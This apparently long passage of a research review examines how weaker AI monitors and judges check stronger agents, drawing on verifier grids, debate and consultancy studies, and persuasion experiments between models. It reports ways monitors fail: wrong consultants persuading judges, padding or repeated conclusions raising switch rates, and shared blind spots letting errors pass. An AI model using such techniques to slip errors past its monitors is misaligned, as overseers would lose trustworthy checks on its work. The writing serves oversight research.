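Subtler errors are only one possible cause of the first result. Each agent's test set included only questions that the agent got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the strong agents' sets probably contained harder questions. Judges also have trouble with unfamiliar answers. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong agents' answers did worse on weak agents' answers, by up to 3.4 points, although weak agents' errors should be easier to catch.

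The gain from retraining is better evidence because the test answers stayed the same. A judge of the same size got better at judging strong agents after training on their work. It could therefore learn to catch some of the errors it had missed, so a false acceptance rate measured on an untrained monitor may overstate the monitor's limits.

Singh and colleagues' test can't show whether judges accept more from stronger agents, because a judge must always reject one of the two answers. The losses in their test are also much smaller than the fall from 92% to 66% in the invented example. But their agents, questions and judges differ too much from Zhou and colleagues' to check one result against the other.

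### How much a better monitor helps

In Zhou and colleagues' grid, better solvers are usually better verifiers. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with the verifier's own pass rate, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, it levels off at around 65%.

A better monitor also helps less when the agent is strong. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B each discard the solutions it judged wrong, then measured how much the share of correct solutions rose. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the agents got stronger, because both verifiers caught a smaller share of errors and the gap between them narrowed. With strong agents, neither filter raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 percentage points. In language reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strongest agent's errors than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o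 was slightly more accurate overall.

If weak monitors deferred to strong agents because of the capability gap, a stronger agent should raise the weak monitor's false acceptance rate by more than the strong monitor's. In the grid, the strong monitor's rate rises by more percentage points. But the weak monitor caught fewer errors to begin with, so its TNR had less room to fall. Suppose a strong monitor's TNR falls 60 points, from 80% to 20%, and a weak one's falls 44 points, from 50% to 6%. The odds of rejecting an error still fall about sixteenfold for both. The weak monitor's smaller change in percentage points is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of the capability gap.

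If a weaker agent's errors are easy to catch, checking can make up for its lower accuracy. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's solve rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

Most of the models in the grid came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, and the Qwen3 models followed later in 2025. The agents that companies use in late 2026 are far more capable, so the 83% figure is a poor guide to them, even if the trend still holds. Most of the verifiers also reasoned only briefly, so Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers in a mode that lets them reason at length. Longer reasoning seems to help. Both models still caught fewer errors from stronger agents, but the decline looks smaller. They also caught more errors on easier problems, which the ordinary verifiers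 did not do consistently.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested newer agents on harder work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for more than a short final answer. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 verifiers, with a balanced accuracy of 87% on individual steps. Llama-3.3-70B reached 54%, and its scores imply it accepted about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones.

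Llama's result was typical of the weaker verifiers, which marked nearly every step correct. Every verifier reviewed the same work, so differences between agents can't be the cause. If weak verifiers had only been guessing more, they would also have rejected more correct steps. They rejected fewer, which suggests that they are more lenient. That leniency need not come from respect for the author, because a monitor that approves whatever it can't fault would be just as lenient with anonymous work, whoever wrote it.

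When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude checked one another's solutions and their own, all three caught the most errors in the work of Claude, the weakest solver. This agrees with the larger grid. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct. With only three agents, these differences may reflect other traits of particular models as much as their strength.

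### When checking takes less skill than solving

A monitor may be less outmatched than a large gap in solving ability suggests. Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that each of the three models got right with the share it judged accurately when checking its own solutions. On most problems the share judged accurately was higher, and they conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the agents they check.

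That conclusion needs some care, because the solving rate is easy for a verifier to beat. If 58% of the steps in a solution are right, a verifier that accepts every step will judge 58% of them correctly, matching the solving rate without checking anything. It only has to catch one error, without raising any false alarms, to do better. Claude called most steps correct whoever wrote them, so it could easily beat the solving rate.

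In Xu's test, a monitor should notice errors such as a blood type given in place of an address. This takes almost no problem-solving skill, and a 20-line program catches every such error. Nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, and the best reached 70%.

The more capable models were not detectably better. The rank correlation between capability and the monitors' shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71). With only nine models, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 0.75. The result is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one, so it doesn't contradict the high correlations that Zhou and colleagues found among 15 verifiers on problems that do take skill.

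Changing the instructions had a much clearer effect. Adding one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. In a harder version, the leaked value looks just like the customer's own, so the monitor needs something to compare it with. Models did well only when they had this evidence and a rule for comparing. Xu gave six models the customer's true value and a rule, and they made no mistakes. With the true value but no rule, they averaged 68.2%. With the rule and a second run of the same request, all nine models averaged 90.0%, but when they had to imagine the second run, they did no better than chance.

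Monitors with similar balanced accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On cases that no monitor could decide, Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless responses. Only Llama's errors would look like deference. Xu varied only the monitor and used fixed text in place of an agent, so these results concern the monitor's own capability and don't show how it would treat a stronger agent.

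### Errors the monitor would have made itself

A monitor may accept an agent's error because it would have made the same error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this with six vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models answered medical questions from five datasets, then each checked its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

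To test whether the models were just lenient in general, Jin and colleagues had each of the six judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted for some verifiers accepting more answers overall and for some models' errors being accepted more often by all verifiers. For each model, the odds of accepting its own errors were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times the odds of accepting other models' errors. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

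A strong model that prefers its own answers may often be right. Zhou and colleagues cite *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) for a strong correlation between how well a model solves problems and how accurately it evaluates answers. Correctness can't justify the preference Jin and colleagues found, because every answer in their comparison was wrong.

When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing the first answer, the models repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. A model might recognise its own style even when nobody names the author, but that can't explain this result. A monitor that reaches the same wrong answer independently isn't deferring when it accepts that answer from an agent.

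A more specific check helped somewhat, as it did in Xu's tests. Jin and colleagues had the model look for one visible detail that would distinguish the accepted answer from an alternative, without telling it what either answer was. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. All six models are small, and medical images may be an unusually hard case, so the effects may differ in size for text or code.

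Shared blind spots probably affect the grids too. Zhou and colleagues cite *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which found that checking works particularly well when the verifier and the agent come from different model families. Their most striking figure, the 83% false acceptance rate, comes from one Qwen model checking another, while the 32% comes from a Qwen model checking a Llama model. The decline appears for nearly all verifiers, so being from the same family can't explain all of it, but it may have exaggerated the decline in this example.

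## Weaker judges who hear one stronger model, or two that disagree

Unlike the grids, consultancy and debate let an experimenter separate an answer from the argument for it. The experimenter can record the judge's choice with no argument, with an argument for the right answer, and with an argument for the wrong one.

### More persuasive consultants and debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this design to test what happens as the arguing model gets better. Their questions came from a reading test about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, and each had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the consultants and debaters could read the story. The judge saw at most 900 words of argument over three rounds, including quotations that a tool marked as verified if they matched the text.

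The judge was weaker only because it hadn't read the story. In many runs, GPT-4-Turbo both argued and judged. Khan and colleagues varied the consultant's strength by having it write up to 32 versions of each argument and using a model to pick the most convincing. A "stronger" consultant in these results is therefore more persuasive, but may know no more about the story than a weaker one.

Without help, model judges got 48% of the questions right and people got 60%. A consultant raised these figures to 54% and 78%, and a debate raised them to 76% and 88%. As consultants became more persuasive, model judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate, but the judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

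Some simple algebra explains part of this. Let T be the share of correct consultants whose answer the judge accepts, and F the false acceptance rate. Since half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer,

agreement with the consultant = (T + F)/2

accuracy = ½ + (T − F)/2

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it is 80% accurate. If correct and wrong consultants both become more plausible by half a standard deviation, in the signal detection model used earlier for the grids, the judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 49% of wrong ones, and its accuracy falls to 74%. The judge can still tell correct consultants from wrong ones as well as before, but its accuracy falls because it accepts wrong answers 19 points more often and correct answers only 6 points more often.

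Khan and colleagues did find that optimisation helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. They suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, which leaves more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. That may be right, but a ceiling on T would produce the same pattern.

If both debaters become equally more persuasive, their gains cancel out, so the judge's accuracy rises only if skill helps the truthful debater more. Skill seems to have had this effect in a tournament between 20 debaters built from four models. Debaters earned higher Elo ratings when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Elo ratings, unlike percentages, have no upper limit, so this is better evidence than the consultancy trend.

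Two smaller results bear more directly on deference. Judges did best when the agents could only quote the story, worse when they could also argue, and worst when they could argue but not quote. Arguing therefore mostly helped whichever agent was wrong. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, although their instructions said to trust only verified ones.

A better judge model clearly improved accuracy in debate but barely improved it in consultancy, probably because no judge, however capable, can tell what a one-sided selection of quotations has left out.

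### Why people believed wrong consultants

Khan and colleagues also collected 953 verdicts from human judges, who chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each of the 161 errors, the team read the transcript, the judge's written explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled one or more causes.

In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. A wrong consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that refuted it, even when the judge asked. In 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer despite having no plausible evidence, and in 11% the judge misread something or overlooked key evidence.

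The 14% is the closest these experiments come to a direct count of deference. It is probably too low, because a judge who can't get contrary evidence from a possibly dishonest consultant should remain unsure, yet many of the judges in the 74% picked the consultant's answer, which must have taken some trust. But they had to choose one of the two answers, and only the consultant's had quotations supporting it, so most of those errors look like a lack of evidence rather than respect for the source. A monitor that can open the agent's files would make fewer such errors, so misplaced trust would account for a larger share of the errors that remain.

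Judges typically err for a different reason when a second model argues the other side. In 67% of wrong debate verdicts, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, which was the most common cause of error.

Khan and colleagues separately tested two weaker agents, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. As consultants, both were much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo, and people judged less accurately when these agents were the debaters. This matches the trends with model judges, though the questions were different. The two agents had nearly the same effect on people, even though their persuasiveness ratings from model judges differed by 139 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. These ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent persuades people, and perhaps to how well it persuades a different model.

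### Judges that have the same information

Kenton and colleagues always used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the agent but varied the judge, from the small Gemma 7B through GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three of their nine sets of questions, the judge couldn't see a source article, as in Khan and colleagues' test. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the agent, so the two could differ only in ability.

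| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge (3 sets) | More accurate | More accurate, except for Gemma 7B |
| Text, nothing hidden (5 sets) | More accurate | Less accurate for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, more accurate for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1) |
| Text with images, nothing hidden (1 set, judged only by Gemini Pro 1.5) | More accurate | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

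On the image questions, the consultant and the judge were the same model with the same information, yet the judge still did significantly worse with a consultant than alone. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time can therefore mislead a judge even when the two are equally capable.

Judges, even the weakest, did best when they could read the hidden article themselves. This is a reason for operators to give a weak monitor the agent's files before giving it the agent's account of them.

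Judges can also defer too little. Asking them to reason in writing before answering made them less accurate or had no clear effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges, when asked to do this, relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning of the consultant or debaters. They didn't test this, but it would fit GPT-4o's wrongful rejections in the grids.

### Consultants that choose their own side

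Open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own side instead of being assigned one at random, is more realistic because a deployed agent also chooses its own answers. As the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions and 71% of the image questions. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced whether or not it had chosen correctly.

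If T and F are equal, the judge's approval carries no information, but the judge could still score well. A judge that would get 65% of the text questions right on its own could reach 84% by accepting everything, though it would catch none of the consultant's errors.

Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen the answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues give a simpler explanation than greater deference to a sincere adviser, which is that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. A weak judge would probably have gotten many of them wrong without a consultant, so the extra errors may reflect inability rather than persuasion. A model may also argue better for an answer it would give anyway, and the data can't rule that out.

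In open debate, a second copy of the agent argues against the chosen answer. Judges then rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more correct ones. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right. Let p be that share, and suppose the opponent lowers F by x points and T by y points. Accuracy changes by

(1 − p)x − py

With p = 0.84, the opponent has to prevent 5.25 points of false acceptance for each point of correct answers it leads the judge to reject, or accuracy falls. An opponent can therefore make a judge far better at noticing errors without raising its accuracy. On the text and image questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate in debate. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the opponent only has to prevent about half a point of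 false acceptance for each point of correct answers rejected.

### Judges who answered before hearing the argument

Persuasion is easiest to see when the same judge answers twice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports on 68 people who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, heard GPT-4o argue, and then judged again. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. GPT-4o could cite sources, including unreliable ones, and the judges could not look them up.

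Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The consultancy average hides a great deal of movement. Rahman and colleagues report the results separately by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge already agreed, and combining these gives the following rates:

| Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge agreed before | Judge agreed after |
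|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

A correct consultant raised the judges' agreement with its answer by 22 points, and a wrong one raised it by about 24. The judges still accepted far more correct answers than wrong ones, but nearly all of that difference existed before the consultant wrote anything. If the judges had been sensitive to the quality of the advice, a correct consultant would have moved them further than a wrong one.

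Those of these judges who started with the correct answer ended with it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant wrongly disagreed with them. But many correct first answers to a true-or-false question are guesses, and giving up a lucky guess is a much smaller failure than giving up an answer the judge knew. If people either knew the answer or tossed a coin, an initial accuracy of 61.4% would mean that they knew it in only 23% of sessions and that more than 60% of their correct answers were luck.

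In consultancy, 40.7% of the correct answers that people had given with low confidence became wrong, as did 26.7% of those given with high confidence. In debate, the high-confidence figure was 13.1%. So guessing explains some of the switching, but a single adviser also talked a fair number of confident people out of correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. After a debate, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate as GPT-4o (70.7% and 69.8%). With a single consultant, Qwen's accuracy was 19 points lower, at about 52%, the largest difference among the five kinds of judge. These figures alone don't show that the weaker judge was easier to mislead, because GPT-4o's difference could have been anything below 19 points, and its accuracy with a consultant anything above 51%.

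### One strong debater and many judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the before-and-after test with a much more capable agent. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. The judges were eight models, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.2, and 507 people across five experiments. Neither side had access to hidden information.

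Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%), although people became more confident. The contrast between the two is uncertain. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 heard a consultant, and with groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, and people who had guessed badly could have improved somewhat just by guessing again.

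Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model judge to face a consultant. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% before it heard any argument to 76.6% afterwards (p = 0.041). Half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, so a judge that always deferred would have scored 50%. Sonnet accepted at most about 47% of the wrong answers, and it accepted that many only if it also accepted every correct one. The consultants therefore persuaded Sonnet on some questions it had got right, but it was far from always deferring.

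In debate, the results for model judges varied widely:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The other two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also lost accuracy, but not significantly.

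Gemma's score fell by almost 25 points, the largest loss in any of these experiments. Deference to a stronger author can't explain this, because Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debate. Gemma could have been persuaded by the wrong side's arguments, or it could have lost track of the debate and stopped using what it knew. Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges often favour an answer because of whether it comes first or second. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, so a judge that chose purely by position would score exactly 50%, close to Gemma's 47.5%. A weak monitor can evidently judge less accurately after reading a stronger model's arguments, whether or not it trusts them.

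Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models may be too weak to follow its arguments. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which debate helped GPT-3.5 but harmed both the weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters. But GPT-5.2, the one model that clearly gained, is probably closer to Opus 4.5 than Sonnet 4 is, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap independently of the judge. Most of the models also began above 84%, which left them little room to improve.

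### Judges that start with a belief

In a second set of runs, Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to give each model judge a general belief about the subject. Some judges had a true belief, such as that supersonic airliners once flew, and others had a false one. Sonnet 4 started at around 92% accuracy with a true belief and at 11% to 13% with a false one.

| Sonnet 4's starting belief | With a consultant | With a debate |
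|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

The consultant pulled both groups away from their starting belief, which made the wrongly primed group more accurate and the correctly primed group less accurate. Debate slightly strengthened both groups' starting beliefs. A judge that hears both sides can always find an argument for the answer it prefers, as people with strong opinions often do. Adding an opponent therefore reduces any single agent's influence on a monitor but may leave the monitor's own mistakes uncorrected. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, however, debate raised accuracy in the wrongly primed group from 3.5% to 20.2%.

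These judges also had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been staying in character, so the runs are better evidence of how a model weighs an argument against its prompt than of how a monitor with a mistaken view of its own would respond.

### Adding more weak judges

An operator might also try several monitors. This worked well with human judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Model judges gained much less. Three copies of Sonnet 4, combined the same way, went from 52.5% to 55.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

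Khan and colleagues had earlier taken repeated votes from GPT-4-Turbo. Voting raised accuracy by about 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random mistakes, but a misleading consultant causes the same mistake each time.

Judges also deferred to each other when they were allowed to talk. In panels of three Sonnet copies, a judge that disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, while a judge in the majority changed 8% of the time. When Carro and colleagues required a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. All three judges were the same model, so a model evidently can yield to others that are no more capable than it is. An experiment that finds a monitor yielding to a stronger agent should therefore also check how often it yields to an equal.

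Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve by talking, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges' prompts also gave them varied personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

### When a critic protects a weak judge

Consultants and debaters with assigned sides spend half their effort defending answers they wouldn't give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that artificial element by having a strong model argue for its own solution to a programming or logic problem. In the debate version, a second copy of the model read the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The programming problems came with tests, and the logic puzzles, from ARC-AGI-2, had exact answers, so the researchers could mark every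 verdict.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. As with balanced accuracy, a judge that approves everything scores low. The table orders their five pairs by the difference between the two models' solo solve rates.

| Agent and judge | Task | Gap in solve rate (points) | Change from adding a critic (points of macro-F1) | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
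|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 8.5 | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 8.7 | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 31.7 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50.0 | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |

The capability gap poorly predicts how much a critic helps a judge. The first two pairs worked on the same problems and had almost identical gaps, but a critic helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all. However, the size of the first gain depends on the prompt's wording, and it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

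Where the critic helped, it reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic gave the judge a specific reason for doubt, such as an input that would break the program. Without a critic, the agent's defence of its own solution made judges more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o's arguments had similarly moved people in both directions on claims about COVID-19. On the logic puzzles, such explanations helped judges recognise correct answers but also led them to approve more wrong ones.

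Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better at spotting wrong solutions than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution, and that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. To measure whether judges did this checking, they reviewed a sample of the judges' written reasoning on code and all of it on logic, and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking for each correct verdict. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the agent, it did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts. When it also heard a critic, it did so in 31%, and in the rest it mostly summarised what the two had said.

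The judge stopped checking because others had already given their opinions, which is close to simple deference. But that may not be why the critic failed to help. In both pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge at classifying solutions, so even a careful judge would have had little to learn from it. Both conditions failed in both pairs, and five pairs are too few to separate their effects.

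It is also unclear whether the successful judges checked the critic's claims or deferred to it. Their final scores came within 3 points of the critic's own, as they would have if the judges had copied its verdict. The review of their reasoning suggests that they did check, but a judge can write out a check after it has already decided. A better test would give the same judges a critic that is sometimes deliberately wrong. A judge that verifies would reject many of the false objections that a deferring judge would accept.

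A single opening statement from the critic gave about the full benefit of debate. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts, so operators would gain little from running them. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant that argued for its own solution still did worse than debate, so the improvement came from having a critic examine the first answer and not just from more text or computation.

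Each critic was another copy of the agent it criticised, and when it made a mistake, it had usually endorsed a wrong solution. One would expect this if the two shared blind spots. In those cases, the weak judge heard two stronger models agree on the wrong solution.

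## Persuasion and advice between models of different strength

In some of the consultant experiments, judges answered before and after hearing an argument. Other researchers run the same test on many pairs of models. A receiver model answers a question, reads a sender model's argument for a different answer, and then answers again. Swapping the roles shows whether the outcome depends more on the receiver or the sender, which a study with one strong debater can't show.

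The usual measure is how often the receiver switches, but a monitor that drops a mistaken objection after reading a good explanation has done its job. The harmful switch is from a right verdict to a wrong one. Suppose a monitor working alone rejects a share d of an agent's wrong outputs, and the agent's explanations then talk it out of a share h of those rejections. If explanations never prompt a new rejection,

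false acceptance rate = (1 − d) + dh

The first term covers errors the monitor never caught, and the second covers errors it caught and then let through. If a weak monitor catches 30% of errors (d = 0.3) and is talked out of 80% of its correct objections (h = 0.8), persuasion raises the share of errors it accepts from 70% to 94%. For a strong monitor with d = 0.8 and h = 0.3, the share rises from 20% to 44%. The weak monitor is far easier to persuade, but it had fewer correct objections to drop, so both increases are 24 points.

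Counting only the questions that a receiver first got right isolates h, but it makes the comparison between receivers uneven. A weak model's right answers come from easier questions, and more of them are lucky guesses, like some of the first answers about COVID-19. If a model knows some answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, lucky guesses make up about 22% of its right answers when it scores 60%, but less than 4% when it scores 90%.

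### Weaker receivers switch more

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another on nearly 10,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. They gave the sender a wrong answer and prompted it to assume the answer was true and argue for it. The persuasion rate is the share of the receiver's initially correct answers that it changed to the sender's answer.

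DeepSeek-R1 abandoned 8.2% of its correct answers when the much weaker Llama-3-8B argued against them. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 46.3% when arguing with Hunyuan-7B, and Hunyuan-7B, with its reasoning mode off, abandoned 54.2% when arguing with Qwen3-32B. Both the persuading model and the model being persuaded differ across these three pairs, so we can't tell from these figures alone which one matters. But across the full set of pairs, weaker models generally switched answers more often regardless of which model was persuading them, while stronger models were not clearly more persuasive than weaker ones.

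The correct answer was always option A and the target always option D, so a model that tended to choose A would look resistant to persuasion. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two, the persuasion rates changed but the pattern across models stayed the same.

The weak effect of the sender probably understates how much harder a strong agent is to check. Every sender had to defend a wrong answer that the experimenters had chosen, often on a question so simple that no good argument for that answer exists. A deployed agent defends its own mistakes, and the grids suggest that a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot. Assigning the wrong answer removes that advantage, which makes the experiment a cleaner test of persuasion.

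### Thinking, length and repetition

Three of the seven models have an optional reasoning mode. Turning it on for the receiver lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 percentage points on average when the sender showed only its argument, and by 10.4 points when the sender also showed its reasoning trace. Turning it on for the sender, with the trace hidden, made Gemini 2.5 Flash less persuasive by 8.7 points and Qwen3-32B by 2.4, but made Hunyuan-7B more persuasive by 1.7. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model that reasons before defending a false answer puts conflicting material into its argument.

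Showing the sender's trace to the receiver raised the persuasion rate by 21 points on average. To test whether better reasoning explained the increase, Zhao and colleagues replaced the trace with other text, using Hunyuan-7B as the sender and Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver. The first three substitutes below were exactly as long as the original trace.

| What the receiver saw besides the argument | Persuasion rate |
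|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The sender's own reasoning trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding had nearly the same effect as reasoning, and repetition had a larger one. The rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. None of this text is evidence, so switching because of it looks like deference. But the receiver may instead be losing track of the question, as a 7-billion-parameter model might after reading hundreds of random tokens.

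The last row shows that a trace's content still matters. Gemini is the stronger model, yet its trace made the argument less persuasive, probably because the trace conflicted with what Hunyuan had written.

These results complicate any comparison of weak and strong senders. If a stronger model writes longer arguments, a receiver may switch more often because of length alone. An experimenter would have to match the lengths to find out whether better arguments also make receivers switch more often.

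### Receivers differ more than senders

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on three binary tasks: detecting sarcasm, classifying sentiment as positive or negative, and answering yes-or-no common-sense questions. They ran each item ten times to measure how the probability of an answer changed, because some single switches would have happened without any influence. Their influence score runs from 0, for no movement towards the sender's answer, to 1, for complete adoption. A separate backfire score measures how much more likely the receiver becomes to give its first answer.

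Among the four developers' largest models, average scores varied about twice as much between receivers as between senders, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the receiver matters more, but not with the claim that weaker receivers are easier to influence. Gemma-27B was the most easily influenced on all three tasks, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89. On sarcasm, the smallest of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was the hardest to influence, at 0.28, and also the most persuasive sender.

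Gemma's first answers gave no sign of this. It classified about 98% of the sarcasm items the same way in all ten runs, but it put 92% of them in one class, although the true labels split almost evenly. Its consistency therefore probably reflects a default answer rather than confidence, and a default is easy to give up. An operator who judges a monitor's resistance to argument by its consistency could be badly wrong.

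Size comparisons within a family give the most direct test of the capability gap. If the gap drove persuasion, a large sender should move a small receiver much more than a small sender moves a large receiver. Averaging the scores that Laustsen and colleagues report for each combination of first answers gives these results:

| Receiver and sender | Sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
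| Gemma 4B, moved by Gemma 27B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 27B, moved by Gemma 4B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 7B, moved by Qwen 72B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 72B, moved by Qwen 7B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The gap in model strength predicts the behavior of the Qwen models but not the Gemma models. In the Llama family, too, the smaller model was about as persuasive as the larger one or more so. Larger senders had an advantage in the overall averages, but mostly because of pairs in which a model argued with a copy of itself. A model can disagree with its copy only on items where it sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other, so those pairs cover a different set of items, on which the model is less certain.

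These data also allow a rough check of whether the gap in strength between two models matters beyond each model's own strength. If it does, replacing a small sender with a large one should affect the small receiver more than the large one. On items where both models had given mixed answers, this held in three of six comparisons in the Gemma and Qwen families, in one case by only 0.02. The check shows no sign of a large, general interaction, but it could easily miss a modest one because some comparisons rest on just over 30 items and pairs of identical models cover different items from mixed pairs.

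Small senders' explanations backfired more than large senders' did, especially in the Gemma and Qwen families, perhaps because receivers treated a poor justification as evidence for their own answer. This helps a monitor when a weak agent is wrong, but when the agent is right, a clumsy explanation might make the monitor less likely to accept its output than no explanation would.

Laustsen and colleagues also swapped the two models' answers and explanations, so that each model saw the other's opinion presented as its own and its own presented as the other's. Llama-70B and gpt-oss-20b both gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's explanation whichever way it was presented. The content of an opinion therefore mattered more than whose it appeared to be. However, gpt-oss-20b's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama's only 7, so length may again explain part of the effect.

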